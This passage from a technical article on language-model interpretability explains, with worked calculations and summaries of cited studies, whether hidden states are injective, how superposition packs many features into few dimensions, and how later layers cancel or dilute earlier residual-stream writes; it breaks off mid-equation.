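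This is consistent with both the theorem, which assumes coordinates are real numbers with unlimited digits, and the tests. Five billion pairs are a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and if states were spread evenly over 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values, a search of that size would have practically no chance of finding a collision.

The count also includes every possible sequence of tokens, almost all of which are gibberish. Ordinary text is far more predictable. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in the *LEACE* experiments had a loss of 0.69 bits per byte, or about 2.8 bits per token if a token averages four bytes. At that rate, 65,536 bits could specify about 24,000 tokens of ordinary text. This is an upper limit on what one state could hold, and nothing suggests that models use their states so efficiently.

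The limit applies to a single state. When the states at all positions are available, as they are to SipIt, each new token adds another 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many as are needed to specify the token.

### Repetitive prompts and near-collisions

We can't tell from the counting argument which prompts collide. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, found a family of prompts whose states come very close together. They compare a prompt with a copy that has the last token repeated once more. They prove that if the effect of position fades with distance, the two final states become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, which they call representational collapse.

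Two different prompts can reach the same state mainly because attention averages over tokens. Suppose a head attends equally to every token in a prompt of 1,999 ones followed by a zero, and copies the value of each digit. The average is 0.9995. Adding a second zero lowers it to 0.9990. In bfloat16, the gap between neighbouring numbers just below 1 is about 0.004, so both averages round to 1. A head can give the last token more weight than the others, but as long as its attention scores stay within fixed bounds, any one token's share of the attention shrinks towards zero as the prompt grows.

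Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B how many ones a sequence contained and compared its final states for sequences that differed by a single one. At around 50 ones, the difference was already close to the limit of machine precision. With random digits in place of the ones, the states converged more slowly. In a copying task, putting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, on strings of ones with a single zero at the end. When asked for the last digit, it began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first and it was asked for the first digit. Collapse may explain the errors, but the researchers could not examine Gemini's states. They also suggest another cause, that information from an early token has more paths through the attention layers to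 the final state than information from a late one.

Nikolaou and colleagues saw no such convergence. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3, the smallest distance between states rose over short lengths and then levelled off. They used ordinary prompts, while Barbero and colleagues chose highly repetitive ones, so the results are compatible. The theorems are compatible too, because one concerns prompts up to a fixed length and the other a limit as length grows. In Llama and Mistral, the closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found were mostly pieces of code that differed only in the number of line breaks at the end, which loosely fits the pattern of repetitive prompts converging.

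### What injectivity leaves open

Nikolaou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) describe language models as "injective and therefore lossless". They conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This is correct for an idealised model, but it shows little about what the model has learned, because the theorem also applies to a network with random weights. Such a network has not been trained to put the answers to questions about the prompt into a form that a simple probe or a later layer could read.

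Injectivity also does not show that the model uses the information in a state. In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added the same ending to each: "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next word was always "dog". Yet in Llama-3.1-8B, the final states of any two of these prompts were at least 6.2 apart, about ten times the smallest distance in the search over 100,000 prompts. The final states still distinguished the passages, but their differences did not change the predicted word.

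## Superposition: holding more features than dimensions

Two texts can produce different states without giving later layers an easy way to use the difference, because a neuron responds to a feature only if the feature stands out along the direction that the neuron reads. A 768-dimensional stream has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but predicting ordinary text seems to take many more features. The leading explanation of how models represent them all is superposition, in which features share the stream by using overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm as long as most features are absent from any given text.

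### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to inspect completely. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sets out the mathematics. Each toy network receives a list of feature values f, most of them zero, and compresses it into a shorter vector h = Wf. Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The network then approximates the original list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

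With five features and two dimensions, the directions can form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. The others are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with value 1. Reading along the five directions in turn gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Adding an offset of −0.31 and then applying ReLU leaves 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Two numbers are therefore enough to identify which of the five features is present, although its value comes out too low.

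The scheme fails when features 1 and 3 are both present. Their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, which lies between them. The output is then 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for features 1 and 3.

Sharing dimensions reduces error if such coincidences are rare. In the simplest case, two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Each is present, with value 1, with probability p, independently of the other. The readout fails only when both are present, which happens with probability p². It then misses both, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p, so sharing is better when p is below ½. At p = 0.05, sharing cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

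The nonlinear step is essential. Shi and colleagues show that a linear probe on the same shared number cannot explain more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. ReLU can explain nearly all of it. This is another way a linear probe can miss information that a model's neurons can use.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues varied how rare and how important the features were. After training, some features had a dimension of their own, others shared dimensions, and the rest were not represented. The features that shared dimensions formed opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra as well as pentagons.

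### Many directions, few active at once

High-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which for d = 768 is 0.036, or about 2° from a right angle. Choosing the directions carefully cannot reduce the overlap much. Under the Welch bound, any set of 20,000 directions in 768 dimensions must include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.035.

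Reading one feature also picks up a little of every other feature that is present. If k others are present with value 1, each adds roughly ±1/√d to the reading. Their signs vary, so they partly cancel, leaving noise of about √(k/d). For k = 25 and d = 768, the noise is about 0.18. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) begins its analysis from this estimate.

Whether 0.18 is small enough depends on how many features there are. Suppose there are 20,000 and a reader counts a feature as present if its reading exceeds 0.5. Each absent feature has only a 0.3% chance of passing this test, but nearly 20,000 are absent, so about 56 pass, more than twice the number of features actually present. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 reduces the errors to about one false alarm and one missed feature.

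The number of features present at once matters more than the total. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) treats about 100 active features, out of some 20,000, as typical of GPT-2 Small. With 100 active, the noise is 0.36, and no cutoff separates present from absent features well. A model with that many active features would need a better arrangement than random directions, such as one where features that often occur together have directions further apart.

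In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate the width a model needs if linear readers must recover every feature to within a fixed error, whichever k features are present. In the worst case, all the interference has the same sign, so for 25 features it could reach 25 × 0.036 = 0.9 instead of 0.18. Keeping k/√d small requires a width d proportional to k². They prove that order k² log N dimensions are enough for N features and that, apart from logarithmic factors, every design needs at least order k².

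Under this formula, doubling the width squares N, the number of features a model can store, because N appears only inside a logarithm. The width must quadruple if twice as many features are present at once.

Fewer dimensions are enough under other conditions. Compressed sensing, a method from signal processing, can recover k active features out of N from only order k log(N/k) dimensions, but it has to search for a sparse set of features that would produce the observed state, which a single layer cannot easily do. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) keep the simple ReLU readout but assume that the active features are chosen at random. With suitable feature directions, the readout then identifies the active features with high probability, even if their number grows as d/log N, almost in proportion to the width d.

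The best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction it is written along. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but both features can still be recovered perfectly by reading "cat" along a direction at right angles to "happy", and "happy" along a direction at right angles to "cat". Interference comes from the overlap between one feature's reading direction and another's writing direction. The k² requirement holds even if the designer freely chooses both the reading and writing directions.

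### Computing with overlapping features

Layers also have to build new features from stored ones. In the earlier XOR example, a single neuron computed whether two bits were both 1, which is their logical AND. But 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs, which is far too many to give each pair its own neuron.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a way to detect many pairs of features using shared neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and has an offset of −1, so it switches on only if at least two features in its subset are present. To check for a particular pair, you average all the neurons whose subsets contain both features. Few features are present at once, so the average is close to 1 if both are present and close to 0 otherwise.

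Computing features in superposition has a limit that storing them does not. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks, n neurons can compute at most order n²/log n features. Their proof counts bits. A network that computes a chosen list of M ANDs must specify that list in its weights, which takes order M log M bits. Layers with n × n weights and a fixed number of bits per weight hold only order n² bits. Doubling the width therefore roughly quadruples the number of features a network can compute, while the number it can store may square. Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the limit, computing M ANDs with order √M log M neurons.

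The results also have to fit back into the stream. If 25 features are present, they form 300 pairs. Writing the ANDs of all 300 pairs into a 768-dimensional stream along random directions would create noise of √(300/768) = 0.63, so a model has to be selective about which combinations it writes.

Noise is a bigger problem for computation than for storage because it can build up. A neuron that reads slightly wrong values writes a slightly wrong result, and the next layer reads that result with added interference. Hänni and colleagues note that the error can grow exponentially with depth. They follow each computing layer with an error-correction layer, which lets a network of width d carry out deep computations with about d^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

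For a single feature that should be 0 or 1, error correction is simple. If x is the noisy reading, then

(ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7)) / 0.4

is exactly 0 for any x below 0.3 and exactly 1 for any x above 0.7. This takes two neurons per feature, however, and an MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has only 3,072 neurons. The correction itself must therefore share neurons between features.

Interference errors also tend to occur together, because every AND that involves a feature depends on the same noisy reading of it. Li, Jiang and colleagues simulated a network that reads all pairwise ANDs from one vector. In one case with an astronomical number of features, the network got every output right on all 4,096 simulated draws, yet the expected number of errors per draw was about 3 × 10¹⁹. Nearly all of that expectation comes from very rare draws on which vast numbers of outputs fail at once. Keeping the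 average number of errors low can therefore take up to twice as many dimensions as keeping the chance of failure low.

These constructions show what weights could do, but evidence that training finds such weights is recent and mixed. One toy network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced its advantage to noise that mixed other inputs into the training targets. Without this noise, the network did no better than one that computed 50 of the functions. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) replaced the squared error in the training loss with the fourth power of the error and argues that the resulting network does compute in superposition. The fourth power gives a few large errors much more weight than many small ones, so ignoring half of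 the functions leads to a high loss. Adler and Shavit also cite later work that found one of their techniques in small networks after ordinary training.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND linearly readable. This is one way a probe can find information that no later layer uses.

### Activation plateaus

If language models compute in superposition, their layers should remove small disturbances spread over many features but respond to a disturbance concentrated on one. Heimersheim and Mendel looked for this in GPT-2 Small. They took an early state of the residual stream at the last position of a short text and rotated it towards a random direction without changing its length. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from a random vector with the same average and covariance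 as real states, the predictions began to change at once. Researchers use the term "activation plateau" for the region around a real state where the predictions barely change.

Plateaus alone are weak evidence about superposition. A commenter on their report pointed out that a model which performs well must give similar answers to similar inputs, so its output should be fairly flat around any real state. Heimersheim replied that this does not explain how the model produces the flatness. The flatness did seem to develop inside the network, because the difference between types of perturbation disappeared when he perturbed the last layer instead of an early one. Heimersheim and Mendel had also found that the model responded sooner to rotations towards other real states, but Heimersheim later lost confidence in that result because a better baseline might explain much of the difference.

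Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, devised a sharper test. They compared the effect of pushing a state along one candidate feature direction with the effect of pushing it along a mixture of two. For each, they measured how far they had to rotate the state at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B before the state near the end of the model changed by more than a set amount. They modelled the response to a perturbation v as

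R(v) = F(Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ·v|ᵖ)

where the fᵢ are feature directions, wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to each, and F is some function of the total. The exponent p describes how the effects of two directions combine. Scale the two directions so that a push of length 1 along either one leaves the plateau. An even mixture of length s has a component of s/√2 along each, so it leaves the plateau when 2(s/√2)ᵖ = 1, or

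s = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

If p = 2, then s = 1 and the mixture works exactly as well as a pure direction. If p is larger, s exceeds 1 and the model is more sensitive to the pure directions than to the mixture, as error correction for features would require.

With p = 2, a model cannot favour more directions than it has dimensions, because the sum is a quadratic form, vᵀAv, and the matrix A has at most d independent directions of sensitivity. In the pentagon, five equal weights give Σ(fᵢ·v)² = 2.5‖v‖² for every v, so the five features get no larger response than any other direction. Unequal weights do not help, because some mixtures of the most sensitive features then produce a larger response than the least sensitive feature does. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

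Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature. The first, contrastive directions, are differences between average states for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second are directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rebuild states as sums of a few directions from a large set. The third are directions found by MELBO, a method that searches for those with the largest effect on later layers. As controls, they used random directions, the directions along which states vary most (PCA), and average differences between randomly paired states.

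| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The comparison with random differences is the most informative, because those directions differ from contrastive ones only in that the paired prompts share no concept. The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. When the researchers gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

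The effect is small. At the median p for contrastive directions, 2.3, an even mixture needs to be only about 5% longer than a pure direction to leave the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their candidate directions only approximate the model's real features, which would lower p. In a toy network that removes noise in superposition, the true feature directions gave p between 3 and 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6.

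A p above 2 shows that a model treats some directions as special, but not that there are more special directions than dimensions. The contrastive results come from pairs of only 33 directions, far fewer than the width of Gemma-2-9B, and a model with a separate dimension and threshold for each feature could also produce p above 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might reflect a general robustness unrelated to error correction, or a tendency to push states back towards the region where real states lie. They also report, from preliminary work, that searching for directions with the highest p turns up some that do not otherwise behave like features.

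### Interference weights

Superposition also creates virtual weights between unrelated features when the direction one feature is written to overlaps with the direction another is read from. Researchers call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, identified interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. The model has 2.9 million parameters, with a stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so every direct connection is an exact product of matrices. Because single neurons respond to mixtures of features, Turner et al. trained a transcoder, a wider and sparser network, to imitate the MLP with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They then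 calculated all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits.

The direct path from input tokens to output logits shows why interference arises. It has about 16.8 million virtual weights (4,096 × 4,096), but the embedding and unembedding matrices that produce them contain only 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore cannot set each virtual weight independently, and a change that improves one shifts many others.

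Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight w that goes straight to the logit of token j, it is

½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the strength of the input to the weight, pⱼ is the probability the model gives token j, and E is the average over text. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when one removes the weight. It is negative if the weight makes predictions worse.

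A large weight can have almost no effect if it acts on a very unlikely token. A weight that adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.000005, while a weight that adds only 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.08.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes correctly by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight worsens every prediction it affects. It does little damage because the other paths through the model strongly suppress "utions", and it is only about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". When the weights from "IN" are ranked by effectiveness, "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens are also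 plausible endings in capital letters.

"E" had the highest total score when the model added up the three paths, although none of them ranked it first. The highest-scoring token was " Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP, but "E" scored fairly well on all three. Looking only at the top token from each path would have given three wrong accounts of what the model was doing.

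Large weights can be helpful or misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, which were helpful. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens, which were ineffective and harmful. A feature that responds to line breaks in code had its largest positive direct weights from positions in the text, but position information from the attention path almost exactly cancelled them. The weights that mattered were negative and kept the feature from responding to other white space.

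Almost all of the most effective weights in the model were helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so effectiveness alone could not separate them.

Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss on new text. The loss started at 3.38 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Removing 70% of the weights raised it by 0.011 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, made the predictions much worse.

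Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing interference would leave a model sparse enough to read like a computer program, but the result was not that sparse. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. They suspect that a different choice of features would give a sparser description, since the same model can look dense in one set of features and sparse in another.

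The study covers one very small model whose training loss was still falling when training stopped, so some of the harmful weights might have shrunk with more training. Training wider models on the same text would help show how much of the interference comes from the narrow stream. The results still matter for wiring maps such as Wang's, which rank connections by size alone.

### Does superposition occur in real language models?

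Whether a state can hold more features than dimensions depends on what counts as a feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) formally states the usual assumption, which is that the state for a text x is Az(x). The columns of the matrix A are feature directions, and z(x) is a list of non-negative feature values, at most K of which are above zero. Without some assumption of this kind, 768 perpendicular directions are enough to describe any state of 768 numbers.

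Much of the evidence for superposition depends on this assumption or has another explanation. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which are often cited as evidence, also occur when features have perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments in which such neurons arose from random initialisation even though every feature could have had its own dimension.

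SAEs have found millions of directions that people can interpret, including about 12 million in Claude 3 Sonnet. But an SAE assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions, and it can score well for reasons other than that assumption being true. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that common scores for SAE features do not separate trained models from random ones. Passing data through a random network even made the data look more like superposition. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

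Superposition is also consistent with how larger models improve. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), strong superposition makes the loss fall roughly in proportion to 1/d as the width d grows. The average squared overlap between random directions shrinks at the same rate. Language models show a similar trend, but Shi and colleagues say its mechanism has not yet been established.

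The vocabulary provides much firmer evidence because the features are known to be tokens, and they are sparse because exactly one is present at each position. GPT-2 Small has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token embeddings cannot all be perpendicular. This is why Turner and colleagues emphasize the connection from "IN" to "utions", which involves only tokens and logits and does not depend on the transcoder. The connection shows interference in a trained model between more items than the stream has dimensions, but it does not show that features the model computes, such as whether a text is a legal document, share the stream in the same way.

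Even the number of those features can depend on how one describes them. If a model placed the seven days of the week around a circle, one could call them seven overlapping features or one feature that takes up two dimensions. The pentagon can be described in the same two ways if only one of its features is present at a time. Shi and colleagues cite language-model studies that found quantities laid out along curves and concepts that span several dimensions, though nobody knows how common these are.

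It also seems unclear whether even a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse, according to Hänni and colleagues. The answer affects how much superposition can explain, because the noise in each reading grows with the number of features present. If 400 features were typically present in a 768-dimensional stream, random directions would give noise about 0.72 times as large as the signal.

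## Erasure: how later layers remove what earlier layers wrote

A feature that no later layer uses can still interfere with how those layers read other features, so discarding it can help the model. Some newer architectures have an explicit operation for this. A standard transformer can only add to the stream, but it can get much the same result in three ways. A later component can cancel a write by adding roughly its negative, which is what erasure means here. The stream can grow until normalisation makes the old write small. The write can also stay at full size in a direction that no later component reads.

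Of the three, only cancelling removes the write from the stream. The state itself doesn't show whether any later component reads the write's direction. Testing that requires deleting the write and checking whether the output changes.

### A head whose output disappears

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, measured cancelling directly. They used GELU-4L, a small model in the style of GPT-2 with four layers, eight heads per layer and a stream of 512 dimensions. To track a write b, they computed its projection ratio in another vector a, such as a later state:

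PR(a, b) = a·b / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means a contains the full amount of b, 0 means it contains nothing along b, and a negative ratio means it points partly against b. If b is 2u and a later component adds −1.5u, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.25. The formula is linear in a, so the ratio for a state is the sum of the ratios for everything that components have added to it, and we can calculate how much each component contributed to a fall.

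Janiak and colleagues ran the model on 300 samples of its training text. The clearest case of erasure was L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, counting from zero). Its projection ratio was about 1 just after it wrote, stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention step in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 helped remove L0H2's output, and the median ratio of their combined write was −0.907. In a quarter of cases that ratio was below −1.128, so the heads removed more than L0H2 had written.

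The six heads might have written in that direction for reasons unrelated to L0H2. To check, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the states that the six heads copy from, but left the heads' attention weights unchanged. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12. They estimate that about 85% of the removal in layer 2 depends on the heads reading what L0H2 wrote. The ratio still fell somewhat after that point, so later components seem to contribute to the removal too.

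They define erasure as three steps: a component writes something, later components use it, and another component removes it. The experiments are good evidence for the writing and the removal, but they do not identify a component that uses L0H2's output in between, or show that later layers write anything else into the space it occupied.

### Credit for an effect that never arrives

Direct logit attribution does not account for how later layers respond to a component's write. If later heads cancel that write, the score still includes an effect that never reaches the output.

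Janiak and colleagues looked at the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 text samples. They calculated how much L0H2 appeared to contribute to the difference between the two logits, and did the same for the part of the six erasing heads' output that depended on L0H2. The two scores had a correlation of −0.70. The best-fitting line had a slope of −0.61, so for every unit that L0H2 appeared to add, the erasing heads removed about 0.61 on average.

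To expose the problem, they then chose four tokens whose output directions line up with what L0H2 writes: "bottom", "State", "Church" and a double underscore. They wrote a prompt that each token naturally completes, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model's logit for "bottom" was 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and attribution assigned a significant share of this difference to L0H2. But when they replaced L0H2's input with 300 unrelated texts, its score hardly changed. The same replacement greatly changed the scores of the other heads that attribution ranked highest.

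L0H2 therefore pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text is about, and the heads in layer 2 cancel much of that push. This suggests that at least part of what they erase is nearly constant. A constant carries no information about the text, so removing it would not discard anything the model had computed from the text.

The study covers one head in one small model and uses prompts built to mislead, so it doesn't show how often attribution goes wrong in this way. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging scores over prompts with different correct answers and checking those scores with activation patching.

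### Neurons that write against what they read

Researchers can also look for possible erasers in a model's weights. Suppose a ReLU neuron reads along a unit direction r and writes −r, so that the cosine between its reading and writing directions is −1. If the state it reads has a positive component s along r, the neuron adds −s along r, which removes that component.

Elhage and colleagues reported hints of clearing in both neurons and attention heads. Some neurons had a strongly negative cosine similarity between their input and output weights. Some heads attended mainly to the current position and had a copying matrix M that turns some directions into negative multiples of themselves. If Mu = −u, a head that attends only to its own position adds −u to the stream, which removes u. They cautioned that such components might delete information only under particular conditions, rather than routinely.

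Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, calculated these cosines in models with the GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium architectures and in Pythia-160M. Almost all the neurons that were active on a very large share of tokens had nearly opposite reading and writing directions. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the layers. Routine clearing would need neurons like these, since a neuron can only clear something when it is active. But Gurnee and colleagues list the pattern among results they do not fully understand, and they did not test what these neurons do.

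They also found that the cosines rarely go below about −0.8. A neuron with a cosine of −0.8 that removes one unit along r must also write 0.75 units at right angles to r, so even the most strongly opposed neurons could be moving information to a new direction as well as removing it from the old one.

Most newer models use gated neurons, which have two reading directions. Such a neuron adds Swish(g·x)(r·x)w to the stream, where g is the gate direction and Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared r and w in 12 such models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They found nearly the reverse of the GPT-2 pattern. In the early-middle layers, the median cosine between r and w was positive, so a typical neuron there strengthens what it reads when its gate is open.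 The median turned negative only in later layers.

Neurons that clearly oppose what they read are also uncommon in these models. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of neurons write along one of the directions they read, with a cosine cutoff of 0.5. More than 80% of those are in one class, which strengthens r when the gate is open. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the opposing neurons near the end of the model remove attributes that aren't needed to predict the next token, but they had not yet tested this with ablations.

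A neuron with opposed weights can strengthen a direction instead of removing it. One late neuron in OLMo-7B has the weights of a neuron that removes the direction for "again". But when "again" is only weakly present, Swish can return a small negative number, which flips the sign of the neuron's write and strengthens "again".

### Tests in larger and newer models

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied whole layers in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They ran it on ten grade-school maths problems and measured the cosine between each layer's output and the state it was added to. The cosine was near zero at the first layer, then mostly positive for a stretch. In the rest of the first half, it was negative for most layers, meaning their output partly cancelled the existing state. It switched sharply to positive around the middle, and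 later layers mostly reinforced the existing state. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the same test to more models and uses the layer where the sign switches as one measure of how much of its depth a model uses.

This cosine is an imprecise measure of erasure. Suppose the state is 2u + 10v, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, and a layer removes all of 2u. The cosine is only −0.20. If the same layer also writes 6 units in a new orthogonal direction, the cosine moves to −0.06, although the layer still removes all of 2u. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that new features can go unnoticed in this way, and that because of superposition, a negative cosine may not mean that a feature was removed.

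Their result also seems to conflict with that of Gerstner and Schütze, who studied smaller models, including several from the Llama family, and found strengthening in the early-middle layers and opposition near the end. The two studies measured different things. Csordás and colleagues compared the real outputs of attention and MLPs with the whole state, which a few large directions may dominate. Gerstner and Schütze weighted all neurons equally, including those that are rarely active. Neither study traced a particular write from the component that made it to the one that removed it.

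*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured how well individual writes survive in a newly trained model with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small. A write made before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the final state, while one made in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. Some of the difference is unsurprising, because an early write passes through more layers. Oskin also attributes the difference to the bottom two layers, which remove the input token from the directions that represent tokens and store it elsewhere in the stream, so the token's identity is not lost.

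*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* traces features from layer to layer in GPT-2 Small, using sparse autoencoders and ablations. On the text "Copyright (C", a chain of features related to words beginning with C strongly raised the activations of two features in the last layer, while a chain related to acronyms strongly lowered them. The post argues that one can see which layer writes a hypothesis about the next token and which layer removes it. Its own checks support this only weakly, since ablating the chains on random web text had seemingly random effects, and keeping only the features in a chain ruined the model's output.

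### Fading tokens at the ends of words

Some evidence for erasure comes from probes. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from states in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Llama-2-7B splits "northeastern" into four tokens, "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means much by itself.

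At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens did not show this drop. The same drop occurred at the ends of multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles. Feucht and colleagues think the early layers replace information about the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

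They call this token erasure, but they measured a drop in how well probes could decode the token, and did not look for a component that writes the negative of the token's embedding. They trained the probes on a random sample of ordinary text, in which most tokens do not end a name. If the model moves the token's identity to a different direction only at the ends of names, the probes could miss it. The identity is probably still recoverable in principle, since SipIt rebuilt every test prompt from the states of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of these models.

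Feucht and colleagues also used the effect to search for words. They scored token sequences by how far the probes' confidence fell between layers 1 and 9. On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences this method picked out in Llama-2-7B were multi-token words or names, compared with only about 5% in Llama-3-8B. The newer model has a vocabulary four times as large, and many of its sequences were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists".

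### Old writes in a growing stream

A write can also lose influence without anything cancelling it. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the lengths of states in a range of models. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the states grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers, this comes to a factor of

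1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9

LayerNorm's divisor grows as the residual stream grows, so what layer 5 writes reaches layer 41 at about a fifth of its earlier strength, even if no later layer changes it. At this rate, it loses half its strength about every 16 layers.

Heimersheim and Turner suggest that this growth is useful because exact cancellation is hard. A component reads only the normalised state, so if the stream holds 2u, the component receives (2/σ)u, where σ is the divisor. If it multiplies this by a fixed learned number −c, it writes −2(c/σ)u, which cancels 2u only if c equals σ. If σ is 20% larger than c on some other text, the component writes −1.67u and leaves 0.33u behind. Making new writes larger doesn't require matching σ or what is already in the stream.

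They found that the matrices heads use to copy information also grow with depth, at roughly the same rate as the heads' outputs, so training has built at least part of the growth into the weights. But Heimersheim wrote in the discussion below the post that they had "only a guess" about why.

Csordás and colleagues point out that the stream should get longer simply because layers keep adding to it. If every layer added a write of equal length at right angles to all the others, the stream's length would grow with the square root of the number of layers. Ignoring the embedding, that gives a factor of √(41/5) ≈ 2.9 over the same stretch, compared with 4.9 in GPT2-XL.

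Growth also weakens some old writes more than others. A write at right angles to the state must be about 30% as long as the state to lengthen it by 4.5%, since √(1.045² − 1) ≈ 0.30. Heimersheim and Turner observed far more growth than writes at right angles would have produced, so the actual writes must point partly along the existing state and strengthen some of what it already holds.

Later layers do not always outweigh earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, layer outputs became much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the model and grew again only in the last few layers.

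In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the stream even gets shorter. Adding a write w to a state x gives

‖x + w‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·w + ‖w‖²

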